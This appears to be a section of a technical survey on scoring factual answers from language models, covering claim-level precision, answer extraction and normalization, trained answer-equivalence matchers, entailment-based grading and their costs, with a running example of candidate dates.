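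Amatya and colleagues checked 300 of VeriScore's decisions by hand and found the opposite error, in which it rejected supported claims. VeriScore agreed with the two graders' consensus on 84% of claims (kappa 0.65), while the graders agreed with each other on 78% before settling their differences. On the claims where the graders agreed from the start, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If it accepted about as many of these claims as it rejected, it accepted only about 4% of the unsupported ones, compared with 50% in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The two studies used different texts and evidence, so a checker's accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

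A true claim is labelled "unsupported" if the search finds nothing about it, so precision depends partly on the choice of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. Jafari and colleagues measured the same Llama model's precision on biographies at only 8.0%, compared with 35.1% in the web-search test, although both studies used VeriScore's method to split answers into claims. Jafari and colleagues also counted claims without evidence separately from contradicted ones, and found that claims without evidence were the largest group for every model and dataset. The share of contradicted claims is therefore more direct evidence of false additions than low precision is.

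### Where claim-level scoring fails

The first step, splitting, can be done in more than one valid way. The Curie reference has five sentences, but a finer split gives 11 claims, since "born in Warsaw" and "born in 1867" can be checked separately. The wrong number of prizes then lowers precision to 10/11, or 0.91, instead of 0.80. Automatic splitting also varies between runs. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

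Splitting can also change the meaning. "Critics claimed that Pierre had done most of the work" may become "Pierre had done most of the work", which turns a reported opinion into a statement of fact. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks simple sentences whole. It maps how the people, things and dates in a sentence are connected, and checks the connections separately only if the map is spread out or has unconnected parts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because the added noise can cancel the gain in accuracy. It found no criterion that guarantees a split preserves the truth of the original.

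A second failure occurs when claims are true separately but misleading together. "He leaked the documents. He was fired." suggests a punishment, while the reverse order suggests revenge. Both versions contain the same two claims, so they get the same claim-level score. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such texts, made by distorting the story in summaries of books and television episodes while keeping each claim correct. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues more generally that a flat list of true-or-false checks can't express order or grouping. For example, a recipe with all the right steps in the wrong order would pass every check.

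Even a single true claim can mislead. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of someone who has never played. Checking the claim against a source can't reveal the false impression.

Padding can also raise an answer's score. If the Curie answer with "three Nobel Prizes" added five easy true claims, such as that she was a scientist and had a husband, its precision would rise from 4/5 to 9/10 despite the error. Recall based on a target number of claims would also rise. The original human grading by Min and colleagues counted irrelevant facts against the score, but VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim.

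Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers they scored. Using a language model to filter out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual instructions. The filter was too strict, though. In the manual check, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so irrelevant claims probably inflate precision by less than these amounts.

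Claim-level scores are better suited to finding local errors than whole-answer scores. A whole-answer score can be high when an answer gets the topic right but a year or place wrong. For this reason, *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), which tests systems on documents with planted falsehoods, uses both kinds.

### Answers that are lists

Lists avoid most of the splitting problem because the answer already consists of separate items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, wrote a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers have 3 to 10 items, and they score each answer in four steps:

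1. A program extracts the items from the candidate and the reference.
2. It calculates ROUGE-1 for every possible pair of items and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
3. A model judge decides whether each pair matches. Candidate items without a partner count as wrong.
4. Precision, recall and F1 follow from the number of correct items.

Judging a whole list at once agreed poorly with human grading. A judge given the full list tends to accept it when most items look plausible, so it misses invented or missing ones. Pairing candidate items with reference items first is meant to avoid this. It also means the judge doesn't have to compare every candidate item with every reference item.

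People graded 3,313 items from three models to test the method. The model judge agreed with them on 92.8% of items, a kappa of 0.793. A simpler rule, accepting a pair if its ROUGE-1 is at least 0.5, agreed on 89.3%, a kappa of 0.735. The judge disagreed with people about a third less often than this rule did, but the rule still did far better than word overlap usually does on long answers. List items are mostly names, dates and titles, which people rarely paraphrase.

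The rule still rejects some correct items and accepts some wrong ones. It rejects "NE Patriots" as a match for "New England Patriots" because their ROUGE-1 score is only 0.40, but accepts "New York Giants" for "New York Jets" because theirs is 0.67. Word overlap was much more reliable for choosing which items to compare, and people judged 99.7% of the pairings correct. Neither method can recognize a correct item missing from the reference list, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked each list's completeness against only one Wikipedia table.

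## Shortening and extracting answers before scoring

Short factual answers rarely need claim-by-claim checking, so many researchers keep a simple score such as exact match or F1 and change the text they score. They tell the system to answer briefly, cut off its reply at a set point, search the reply for the final answer, or have another language model shorten it. They can also prepare the reference answer so that it matches more wordings.

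### Asking for a short answer

The mildest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt rather than edit the finished answer. This can still have a very large effect on the score. In the LoCoMo experiment from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, changing only the answering prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 18.7 to 36.1 and then to 52.9.

Answer length alone could produce a gap this wide. Suppose the prompts with the highest and lowest scores led to the same correct answers, but the first gave answers as long as the references and the second gave answers with about 4.7 times as many words. F1 would then fall from 52.9 to 18.7. For a three-word reference, the longer answer would have about 14 words, slightly more than B.

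The 34-point range is also much wider than the differences between memory systems that researchers use LoCoMo to measure. When Wu and colleagues compared six systems, the best scored 9 points higher than the worst before any answers were shortened. The two papers used different set-ups, but a new system with a terse prompt could score clearly higher than older ones without remembering anything better.

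An instruction makes scores comparable only if every system gets the same one and follows it. On LoCoMo, Dai and colleagues let each system keep its own answering prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, their system RecMem scored 0.385 on F1 and 72.5 with a model judge, while the rival MemoryOS scored 0.456 and 63.6. The different prompts may partly explain why the two measures rank the systems in opposite order. For their second benchmark, Dai and colleagues gave all systems essentially the same prompt and dropped the length limits to avoid penalizing valid answers that need more words.

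Researchers can also require a format, such as a last line that begins with "Final answer:". This makes the answer easier to find but can change how well the system answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off on multiple-choice questions between constraining the format, which simplifies extraction, and allowing free-form replies, which leaves the model room to reason. A strict limit on the whole reply can therefore lower true accuracy while raising F1. Letting the model reason first and restricting only the last line avoids most of this conflict.

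### Cutting the reply and searching it

A *stop string* is text, often a line break, that marks where the program ends the answer. If a system writes "May 7, 2023" and explains itself on the next line, cutting at the line break keeps only the date. But if the system opens with "Here is what I found:" and a line break, the same cut removes everything after the opening. Cutting at the first full stop would turn "Dr. Smith" into "Dr". B is a single sentence, so neither cut would shorten it.

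A maximum length also shortens the reply, and it can cut off the answer altogether if the model reasons first. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) varied the length of the reasoning on several mathematics benchmarks. In most settings, the program could extract an answer from almost every output, but extraction failed relatively often for Tülu-3-8B-RLVR on MathArena at lengths from 128 to 512.

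Pattern-based extraction searches the reply for a typical phrase and keeps what follows. Programs usually try several patterns in a fixed order. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the same paper used these rules:

1. Take the number after four hash signs.
2. Otherwise, take the number in a LaTeX box.
3. Otherwise, take the number after "the answer is".
4. Otherwise, take the last number that stands alone.

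These rules left less than 0.1% of replies without an answer. That figure doesn't show how often the extracted number was the model's actual answer, because the last rule accepts almost any number. It would take 7 from "She earns $126, working 7 days". In the running example, it would take "2023" from the reference and all six candidates, so every candidate would count as correct.

### Having a model shorten the answer

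A language model can shorten replies that follow no pattern. Wu and colleagues used one to put the output of all their memory systems into a similar form before computing F1 and BLEU-1. They gave the model the question and the answer, and instructed it to return the shortest string that still answered the question accurately, without introductory phrases or explanations. They left the reference out of the prompt, so the model couldn't adjust the answer to match it. The table shows F1 on LoCoMo before and after this step.

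| System | F1 before | F1 after | Gain | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 | 6.96 | 1 | 1 |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 | 1.64 | 2 | 3 |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 | 3.17 | 3 | 2 |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 | 3.15 | 4 | 5 |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 | 4.82 | 5 | 4 |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 | 0.72 | 6 | 6 |

(The 42.89 for Zep is lower than the 46.62 quoted earlier from the same paper, so the two figures probably come from different runs or averages.)

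The systems in second and third place swapped, as did those in fourth and fifth. These pairs were close, so the new order is also uncertain. More importantly, Zep's lead grew from 0.21 points before the step to 4.36 after it, so scoring the original answers had hidden most of its advantage. The BLEU-1 ranking of the six systems did not change, with MemTree second both times.

A small gain may mean that the answers were already short, or that many were wrong and had no credit to recover. F1 alone can't show which applies to A-MEM. The gains are also far smaller than the 34 points in the prompt experiment. A likely reason is that LoCoMo evaluations commonly set strict length limits already.

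### Aliases and normal forms

Some mismatches remain even when the answer is short, because names, dates and numbers have several correct forms. The simplest remedy is a list of *aliases*, other correct names that the program treats as additional references. Under exact match, an alias helps only if it is the whole reply, so a full sentence like B needs extraction first.

Adding "Roosevelt" as an alias for Franklin D. Roosevelt keeps correct short answers from being marked wrong, but it also accepts an answer that meant Theodore. If researchers collect aliases from the replies of the systems they are testing, a later system that words its answers differently is at a disadvantage. Aliases for one answer also don't help with the other correct answers when a question has many. Such questions accounted for a fifth of the false rejections that Kamalloo and colleagues examined.

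For dates and numbers, it is easier to convert both texts to one *normal form* than to list every variant. A date parser can turn "7 May 2023", "May 7, 2023" and "7th of May 2023" into 2023-05-07. It would also match the dates in an example from Dai and colleagues, "2023-03-16" and "16 March, 2023", which share no words. But it may misread "05/07/2023", which means 7 May in the United States and 5 July in Britain.

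Numbers need their own rules because SQuAD normalization deletes all punctuation, including decimal points and minus signs. It turns "2.5" into "25" and "-5" into "5", so exact match would accept answers that are wrong by a factor of ten or have the wrong sign. It also turns "2.00" into "200". *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives "2.00" and "2$" as answers that should count as equivalent. A program can match them by reading both as numbers and dropping the unit, but it would then also match "2$" with "2%". If the unit matters, the program has to convert it, for example from 5 km to 5,000 m, and reject a mismatch.

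### The six candidates after extraction

The next table shows two of these steps applied to the running example. A pattern finds the first date in each candidate, whether the day or the month comes first, and a parser converts it to the normal form. The reference becomes 2023-05-07.

| Candidate | Correct? | Extracted date | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "May 7, 2023" | yes | 2023-05-07 | 0 | 1 |
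| B: full sentence, right date | yes | 2023-05-07 | 0 | 1 |
| C: "8 May 2023" | no | 2023-05-08 | 0 | 0 |
| D: B plus an invented brother | right date, false detail | 2023-05-07 | 0 | 1 |
| E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023" | no | 2023-05-07 | 0 | 1 |
| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | no | 2023-05-07 | 0 | 1 |

Extraction makes both correct answers pass. It also raises B's F1 from 0.46 to 1, above the 0.67 of the wrong date in C. But it creates two false acceptances. F becomes identical to the reference because the pattern leaves out "did not". E passes because the program took the first of its two dates, and would fail if the program took the last. The system being scored never chose between the dates, so either grade reflects the program's choice.

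A language model could keep more of the meaning, perhaps by shortening E to "7 or 8 May 2023" and F to "not 7 May 2023". Exact match would then correctly reject both, but their F1 scores would be 0.75 and 0.86, still higher than C's. Wu and colleagues' prompt has no instruction for replies that don't answer the question, so the model might instead reduce E or F to a single date.

Extraction removes the invented brother from answer D. This is acceptable if the grade concerns only the date, but the score then can't be used to support any claim about how often the system makes things up, because it covers only the extracted string and not the whole reply that a user would read.

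### How often extractors fail

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured extraction errors on replies whose final answers people had marked. They compared the extraction patterns in three popular benchmarking programs (OpenCompass, LM Eval Harness and UltraEval) with GPT-4 and with xFinder, a family of language models they trained to extract answers. One set of 4,961 replies came from prompts that asked the model to end with "The answer is" and its choice, and another set of 4,482 came from prompts without this request. The table shows the share of answers each method extracted correctly.

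| Extractor | Format requested | Format not requested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass patterns | 79.4% | 74.4% |
| LM Eval Harness patterns | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| UltraEval patterns | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4 | – | 69.6% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 93.4% |

The second set also used other tasks and models, so the missing instruction may not explain the whole drop. The figures for OpenCompass and UltraEval cover only multiple-choice letters and mathematics, but they show that the choice of patterns can decide a result. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3% with the LM Eval Harness patterns, 77.0% with OpenCompass and 2.2% with UltraEval. With xFinder it scored 80.2%.

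Extraction errors affect the final grade less often than these percentages suggest. OpenCompass extracted 74.4% of the answers correctly in the second set but gave the right grade to 88.7%. If the model's answer was wrong and the program extracts nothing, the grade is still "wrong", which is correct by luck. The damage therefore falls mainly on correct answers. If extraction fails on a share e of replies, regardless of whether they are correct, and failures count as wrong, then

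measured accuracy = p(1 − e)

where p is the true accuracy, assuming the scorer makes no other errors. With e = 0.06, a model that is right 90% of the time loses 5.4 points, while one that is right 30% of the time loses 1.8. The same failure rate costs the better model more.

xFinder's high accuracy applies to a narrower task than extracting Caroline's date. It receives the type and range of possible answers along with the question and the reply, and Yu and colleagues recommend it for tasks with fixed answers, such as multiple choice and mathematics. By their rules, a reply like E, with two answers and no reasoning that leads to one of them, should get the label "no valid answer". Molfese and colleagues found that extractors based on language models make systematic errors. If an extractor solves the question itself instead of copying the reply's answer, for example, it can turn a system's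 wrong answer into a right one.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues distinguished failures to extract an answer from failures to match the extracted answer to the reference. On 15 benchmarks, they asked 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They extracted the answers with text patterns and scored them with exact match, ROUGE-L or a program that compares mathematical expressions, depending on the task. A language model also labelled every answer as correct or wrong, and its labels agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the pattern-based accuracy and the accuracy calculated from these labels.

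| Model and task | Total difference | From extraction | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B, answers from a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Llama-3 70B failed to follow the format in over 60% of its mathematical answers. Since this lowered its score by 29 points, nearly half of those answers may have been correct. Gemma-3 4B followed the format perfectly when answering from passages, but its score fell even more, often because it wrote a long answer after "Final answer:". A fixed format shows where the answer begins but doesn't make it short, so a long extracted answer still loses points for its length.

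The errors also changed the rankings. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B fell by an average of 17.6 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B rose by 6.2. Trivial differences in replies can make a pattern that works for one family of models fail for another. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, tried several patterns in turn. The first worked on more than 95% of replies from most models but on only about 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

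Answer extraction still fails on some replies from newer models. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), rules for extracting multiple-choice answers found no answer in 6.0% of one set of replies from Gemma-4-31B, 4.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4.0% from Qwen3.5-4B. The main rules fall back on the last valid letter in the reply. When the researchers removed this fallback as a check, the rules found no answer in many long replies from Qwen models, so the results for those replies depended heavily on the guess that the last letter was the final answer.

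Extraction by a language model can be much more accurate than GPT-4 was in the test by Yu and colleagues. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports that its extractor was 98% to 99% accurate on 100 sampled replies. In the one clear error, the extractor missed a change to part of the answer midway through a reply. The human reviewer checked only the five replies flagged as doubtful and ten others, so the estimate assumes that the other 85 were extracted correctly. Even if so, one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

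### Answers that can't be extracted

Some replies contain no answer, and others contain one that the extractor can't find. Researchers treat these replies differently, which changes the score. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of small models on mathematics, counts them as wrong. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, excludes them. *ABCD* picks a random answer when a model gives none.

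Suppose the program extracts answers to 940 of 1,000 ten-option questions, and 470 of those answers are correct. Accuracy is 47.0% if the other 60 questions count as wrong, 50.0% if the researchers exclude them, and about 47.6% if the program guesses at random. A three-point difference can exceed the gap between two systems.

Excluding failed extractions does little harm when they are rare. In *SLMJury*, extraction succeeded on at least 99% of replies for 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The lowest rate was 93.8%, for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MATH, where the program sometimes failed on complicated notation. If hard problems lead to complicated notation more often than easy ones, excluding failures removes hard problems for that model but not for the others. Counting every failure as wrong keeps the set of questions the same, but it mixes mathematical mistakes with formatting mistakes.

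How to score an answer in the wrong format depends on the purpose of the test. If another program will read the output in a fixed format, the wrong format is a real failure. If the test is supposed to measure knowledge, a person or a model judge should look at incorrectly formatted answers before they count as wrong.

### What to report

Other researchers can reproduce a score computed on extracted answers only if they know the following:

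- **Prompt.** The full wording, including any request for brevity or a format, and whether every system received the same one.
- **Length limit.** The maximum output length, any stop strings, and the number of replies that reached the limit.
- **Extraction rule.** The patterns in the order in which the program tries them, including the last resort. If a language model does the extraction, its version and prompt belong here.
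- **Normalization code.** The code itself, because "standard normalization" doesn't show what happens to decimal points, dates or units. The alias lists should accompany it.
- **Share not extracted.** A figure for each system and dataset, with the policy for counting these replies.

Publishing the raw replies as well lets others apply a different extractor without running the systems again.

The share of replies with no extracted answer doesn't include wrong extractions, so researchers should also check a random sample by hand. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) did this with 100 replies per model and found that its extraction patterns were right at least 98% of the time for every model. It counted an empty result as correct if the model had refused to choose, so refusals weren't treated as extraction errors.

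*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows how to report failures by type. Its 18 models produced 5,823 failed attempts, of which 95% were wrong answers, 3% refusals, 2% replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer, and 0.1% errors in the testing software. The paper also calculates the most that the refusals, cut-off replies and software errors could have lowered the benchmark's score, by counting them all as correct.

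## Models trained to decide whether two answers match

Even after extraction, the comparison still depends on shared words. Another remedy is to replace it with a classifier that receives the question, the reference and the candidate, and outputs the probability that the candidate matches. The classifier learns which differences matter from examples labelled by people or a larger model. Unlike most sentence encoders, it receives the question, so it can learn to accept "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" when the question asks which teachers are retiring the most.

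### BEM and answer equivalence

The model for much of this work is BEM, short for "BERT matching", which Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, built to approximate human judgments. They call a candidate *equivalent* to the reference if it meets two conditions, given the question and the source passage:

- It contains all the relevant information in the reference.
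- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive irrelevant material.

The relation works in only one direction. For example, when asked what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, a system may answer "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference is "HIV/AIDS". The system's answer can replace the reference, but the reverse would lose information. In the running example, B meets both conditions, while D fails the second because it adds an invented brother.

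To get realistic training pairs, Bulian and colleagues split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five question-answering models, each on four of the parts. Each model answered the questions in the remaining part. Of the 9,090 answers that differed from the reference, raters judged 69.9% equivalent to it. The researchers trained BERT, an early neural language model, on these judgments.

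On 5,831 test pairs, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time. Token F1 agreed 76.0% of the time with a threshold of 0.5, and 82.9% with a threshold tuned on the training pairs. A symmetrized version of BEM reached only 84.6%, so the direction of the comparison matters. On one system's answers, including the question raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%.

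BEM was trained only on short excerpts. In a small experiment with generative systems, Bulian and colleagues found that it generally accepted answers with more specific details, which can be false. It would therefore probably accept D, contrary to the definition it was meant to learn. BEM was also the classifier that accepted 18 of the 47 unsupported answers in the 2023 study by Kamalloo and colleagues.

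In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found that a similar matcher based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, often accepted a wrong word whose embedding was close to the correct word's, such as "queen" for "king" or "right" for "left". Their own, much simpler matcher predicts the type of question and which of seven grading rules adapted from trivia competitions applies. It then combines these predictions with token F1, precision and recall. It can thus require an exact date for a "when" question but accept "Joseph" for "Joe". However, it can't recognize synonyms such as "cold" and "chilly" if they are missing from its training vocabulary.

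### Matchers for full replies

Newer matchers read the whole reply, including any reasoning before the answer, so they don't need a separate extraction step. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 43,204 labelled replies. To cover many answer formats, they reworded the final sentence of replies, for example from "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". Every model was more than 95% accurate, even on replies from seven benchmarks absent from the training data.

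In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a third label, *invalid*, for faulty questions and for replies that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Researchers can then report these cases separately instead of counting them as wrong. They also catalogued more than 30 patterns of error in automatic matching. One is accepting an equivalent formula when the question asks for a simplified expression. Another is requiring every answer in the reference when it lists alternatives and any one of them is enough.

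The closest current successor to BEM is an encoder with 210 million parameters that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on about a million labelled examples. On four datasets with answers from a passage, its accuracy was between 88% and 91%, compared with 67% to 77% for text patterns and ROUGE-L. On the two datasets that were in its training data, it was more accurate than Gemma-3 12B, a prompted model more than 50 times its size. On CoQA and DROP, which were not in its training data, it reached 88.2%, while Gemma reached 90.0% and 92.5%. A small matcher can therefore be less accurate on new types of question. The same language model labelled the training and test examples, so the encoder's accuracy may be higher partly because it learned that model's labelling patterns.

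### Entailment scoring step by step

An entailment model can compare answers without any training on graded answers. It takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and gives the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Scoring an answer takes four steps:

1. Turn the question and the reference into a statement. The running example becomes "Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on 7 May 2023."
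2. Do the same with the candidate. B is already a statement.
3. Test whether the candidate's statement entails the reference's. If it does, the candidate contains everything in the reference.
4. If needed, test the reverse direction. If the reference's statement entails the candidate's, the candidate adds nothing to the reference.

The table shows the results that a faultless entailment model would give.

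| Candidate | Candidate entails reference | Reference entails candidate |
|---|---|---|
| B: full sentence, right date | yes | yes |
| D: B plus an invented brother | yes | no |
| E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023" | no | yes |
| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | no | no |

A test that checks only whether the candidate entails the reference accepts B and rejects E and F. It handles negation, which word overlap misses, and it doesn't penalize length. But it also accepts D, because a statement with a false addition still entails its true part. Requiring entailment in both directions rejects D, but it would reject D even if the brother had been there, because the reference doesn't mention him.

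F doesn't directly answer a "when" question, so a careless rewrite in the second step could also turn it into "Caroline went on 7 May 2023". The entailment model would then accept it, much as date extraction did.

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, accept an answer if entailment holds in either direction, because many questions leave open how specific the answer should be. One question asks where the television series *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed. The reference is "Oak Island", but "Nova Scotia, Canada" is arguably correct too. The same rule would accept E, and also "2023" as the date of Caroline's visit.

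On ChatGPT's answers to real Google queries, their method agreed with human grades 88.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for word matching and 95.6% for a second human grader. GPT-3.5 did both the rewriting and the entailment test. When smaller models did these steps, agreement fell to 83.2%, so most of the gain over word matching depended on the larger model.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

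*Revisiting NLI* (November 2025) reports that a ready-made entailment model with one addition grades long answers as accurately as GPT-4o. Hoche and colleagues (September 2026) found that entailment models give low scores to pairs of answers that mean the same thing but differ in length.

The method in *Revisiting NLI* skips the rewriting. It puts the question in front of both answers and takes the probability s that the candidate entails the reference. It then adds a flag f, which is 1 if the candidate contains the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression, fitted on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, combines the two:

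P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s + w₂f + b))

(The paper prints the formula without the constant b. With positive weights, the probability could then never fall below the threshold of 0.5, and every answer would pass.)

The test set has 3,000 answers, given by five models to 600 questions, and three people graded each answer. The abstract reports an accuracy of 89.9%, but the results table reports 84.5% for the method and 83.6% for GPT-4o. The two are therefore about equally accurate. The last two columns below are not in the paper but were calculated from its published accuracy and F1 values, and the published correlations confirm them.

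| Scorer | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 82.3% | 13% | 32% |
| Entailment alone | 83.6% | 19% | 9% |
| Entailment plus flag | 84.5% | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 18% | 13% |

About 73% of the answers were correct, so accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 73%. Accuracy therefore hides much of the difference between BEM, which accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers, and the entailment model, which accepted about a tenth. The flag reduced false rejections by about two points and raised false acceptances by about the same amount. GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't show the best a model judge can do.

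Hoche and colleagues measured the average entailment score of answers they knew to be equivalent. They sampled 20 answers to each question and paired the shortest correct one with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin." with "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859." The mean score was 0.29 over 1,000 of these pairs, and 0.27 over another 1,000 that each paired a full sentence with a bare reference such as "Paris".

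| | *Revisiting NLI* | Hoche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | candidate and reference | short and long correct answers, or sentence and bare reference |
| Question in the input | yes, with both texts | not specified for these tests |
| Direction | candidate entails reference | average of both, for short and long answers |
| Word-match flag | yes | no |
| Result | accuracy at a threshold | mean score of equivalent pairs |

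The direction of entailment explains part of the difference. "Charles Darwin" doesn't imply that the book appeared in 1859, so the short answer shouldn't entail the long one. If the long answer always entailed the short one with probability 1, the average of the two directions would be 0.5. The measured average was 0.29, so the mean probability in that direction was at most 0.58. The entailment model therefore often failed to recognize a match even in the direction where entailment should hold.

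The form of the input is a likely reason. "Charles Darwin" alone is only a name, so it can't be true or false. Adding the question or rewriting the answer supplies the rest of the claim. The entailment models may also differ in ability. *Revisiting NLI* used one trained on 33 datasets, while the standard model in Hoche and colleagues' experiments was trained on a single collection of sentence pairs.

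The flag matters less than one might expect, since entailment alone equalled GPT-4o. It would help most when the reference is just a word or short phrase, such as "Paris", because an answer like "The capital of France is Paris" contains it word for word.

The two results also measure different things. A mean of 0.29 for equivalent answers would be harmless if wrong answers averaged 0.05 and the threshold lay between them. One average isn't enough to judge how well a model grades, and this also applies to the mean cosine of 0.91 for altered answers. The low mean does show that a default threshold of 0.5 is risky when the inputs are fragments. A grader comparing an answer with a short reference should include the question with both texts and run the test from candidate to reference.

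### Encoders trained to separate facts from phrasing

Hoche and colleagues estimate uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and treating disagreement among them as a sign that the model may be wrong. No answer serves as the reference, so they wanted a symmetric comparison, in which the order of the two answers doesn't matter. They therefore trained an encoder to give similar vectors to answers that state the same fact.

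They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions, and another language model labelled each answer as correct or wrong. In 1,720 cases, there were at least two correct answers and one wrong one. From each of these they drew a triplet: a correct answer a, another correct answer p and a wrong answer n, each preceded by the question. Training minimizes

loss = max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

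If the cosine is 0.8 for the wrong answer and 0.7 for the correct one, the loss is 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the correct answer's cosine is at least 0.2 higher than the wrong answer's. All three answers respond to the same question, so the model can't separate them by topic alone.

Replacing the comparison step in existing uncertainty methods with this encoder raised the best mean AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. The result depended on which wrong answers were used as negative examples in training. The AUROC was 0.705 with answers to other questions as the negative examples and 0.650 with no negative examples, which was below the untrained encoder's 0.679.

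These AUROCs measure how well disagreement predicts errors, not how well the encoder grades answers. The mean cosines are more relevant to grading:

| Pair of answers | Mean cosine after training |
|---|---|
| Short and long correct answers | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference, both correct | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and copy with the key fact changed | 0.45 |

The encoder separates complete answers well, but a bare reference, the form most datasets store, scores only 0.12 higher on average than an answer with a changed fact. Rewriting the reference as a full sentence before scoring would probably help.

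Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tried the harder task of training an encoder to detect any changed fact in a passage, without a question to indicate which fact matters. The training data consist of 66,610 triplets, each with an original text (about 116 words on average), a much longer rewrite that keeps the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. The loss is lower when the encoder places the original closer to its rewrite than to the near-copy or to other texts in the same training batch.

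Before training, the encoder placed the faithful rewrite closer in only 0.42% of 8,327 test triplets. Training raised this to 29.37%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing. Adeola describes several failures:

- **Omissions lower the score.** A football summary that experts rated fully consistent with its article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, because it left out details.
- **Shared names outweigh wrong relations.** A summary with the right footballers but false claims about one of them rose from 0.41 to 0.89.
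- **Most scores are high.** On a standard entailment test, the mean cosine was 0.89 for pairs with entailment and 0.80 for contradictions, a much smaller gap than before training.
- **Other tasks suffer.** Accuracy on that test fell from 71% to 53%, and the correlation with expert ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

The penalty for omissions would be a serious problem in grading. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a candidate that adds a harmless explanation to a short reference would be penalized as if it had left out part of the reference. The training data may also contain errors, since a language model wrote all the rewrites and altered copies and no one systematically checked their quality.

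### Cost compared with a model judge

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured the time and cost of grading 10,000 short answers. The table also includes the encoder by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, which takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop.

| Scorer | Time for 10,000 answers | Hardware or fee |
|---|---|---|
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | ordinary processor |
| RoBERTa matcher | 5 minutes | one graphics card |
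| Encoder with 210 million parameters | about 33 minutes | laptop processor |
| GPT-4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | $120 |
| Prometheus 2, an open model judge | about 19 hours | one graphics card |

The prices are out of date, but small matchers still need far less computation per answer. GPT-4 was already affordable for a single evaluation, at 1.2 cents an answer. The cost matters more when grading is part of training. In an example from Li and colleagues, a researcher trains three models for three rounds each on 10,000 questions and grades every answer. Grading those 90,000 answers with GPT-4 would have taken 21 hours and cost over $1,000.

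Hoche and colleagues report a further speedup, from about 1.1 seconds per question with an entailment model to 0.03 with their encoder. Their task compares 20 answers with one another in both directions, which takes 380 runs of an entailment model but only one run of the encoder per answer. Most of that advantage disappears when grading one candidate against one reference, because this takes a single entailment run.

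## Language models as judges of answers

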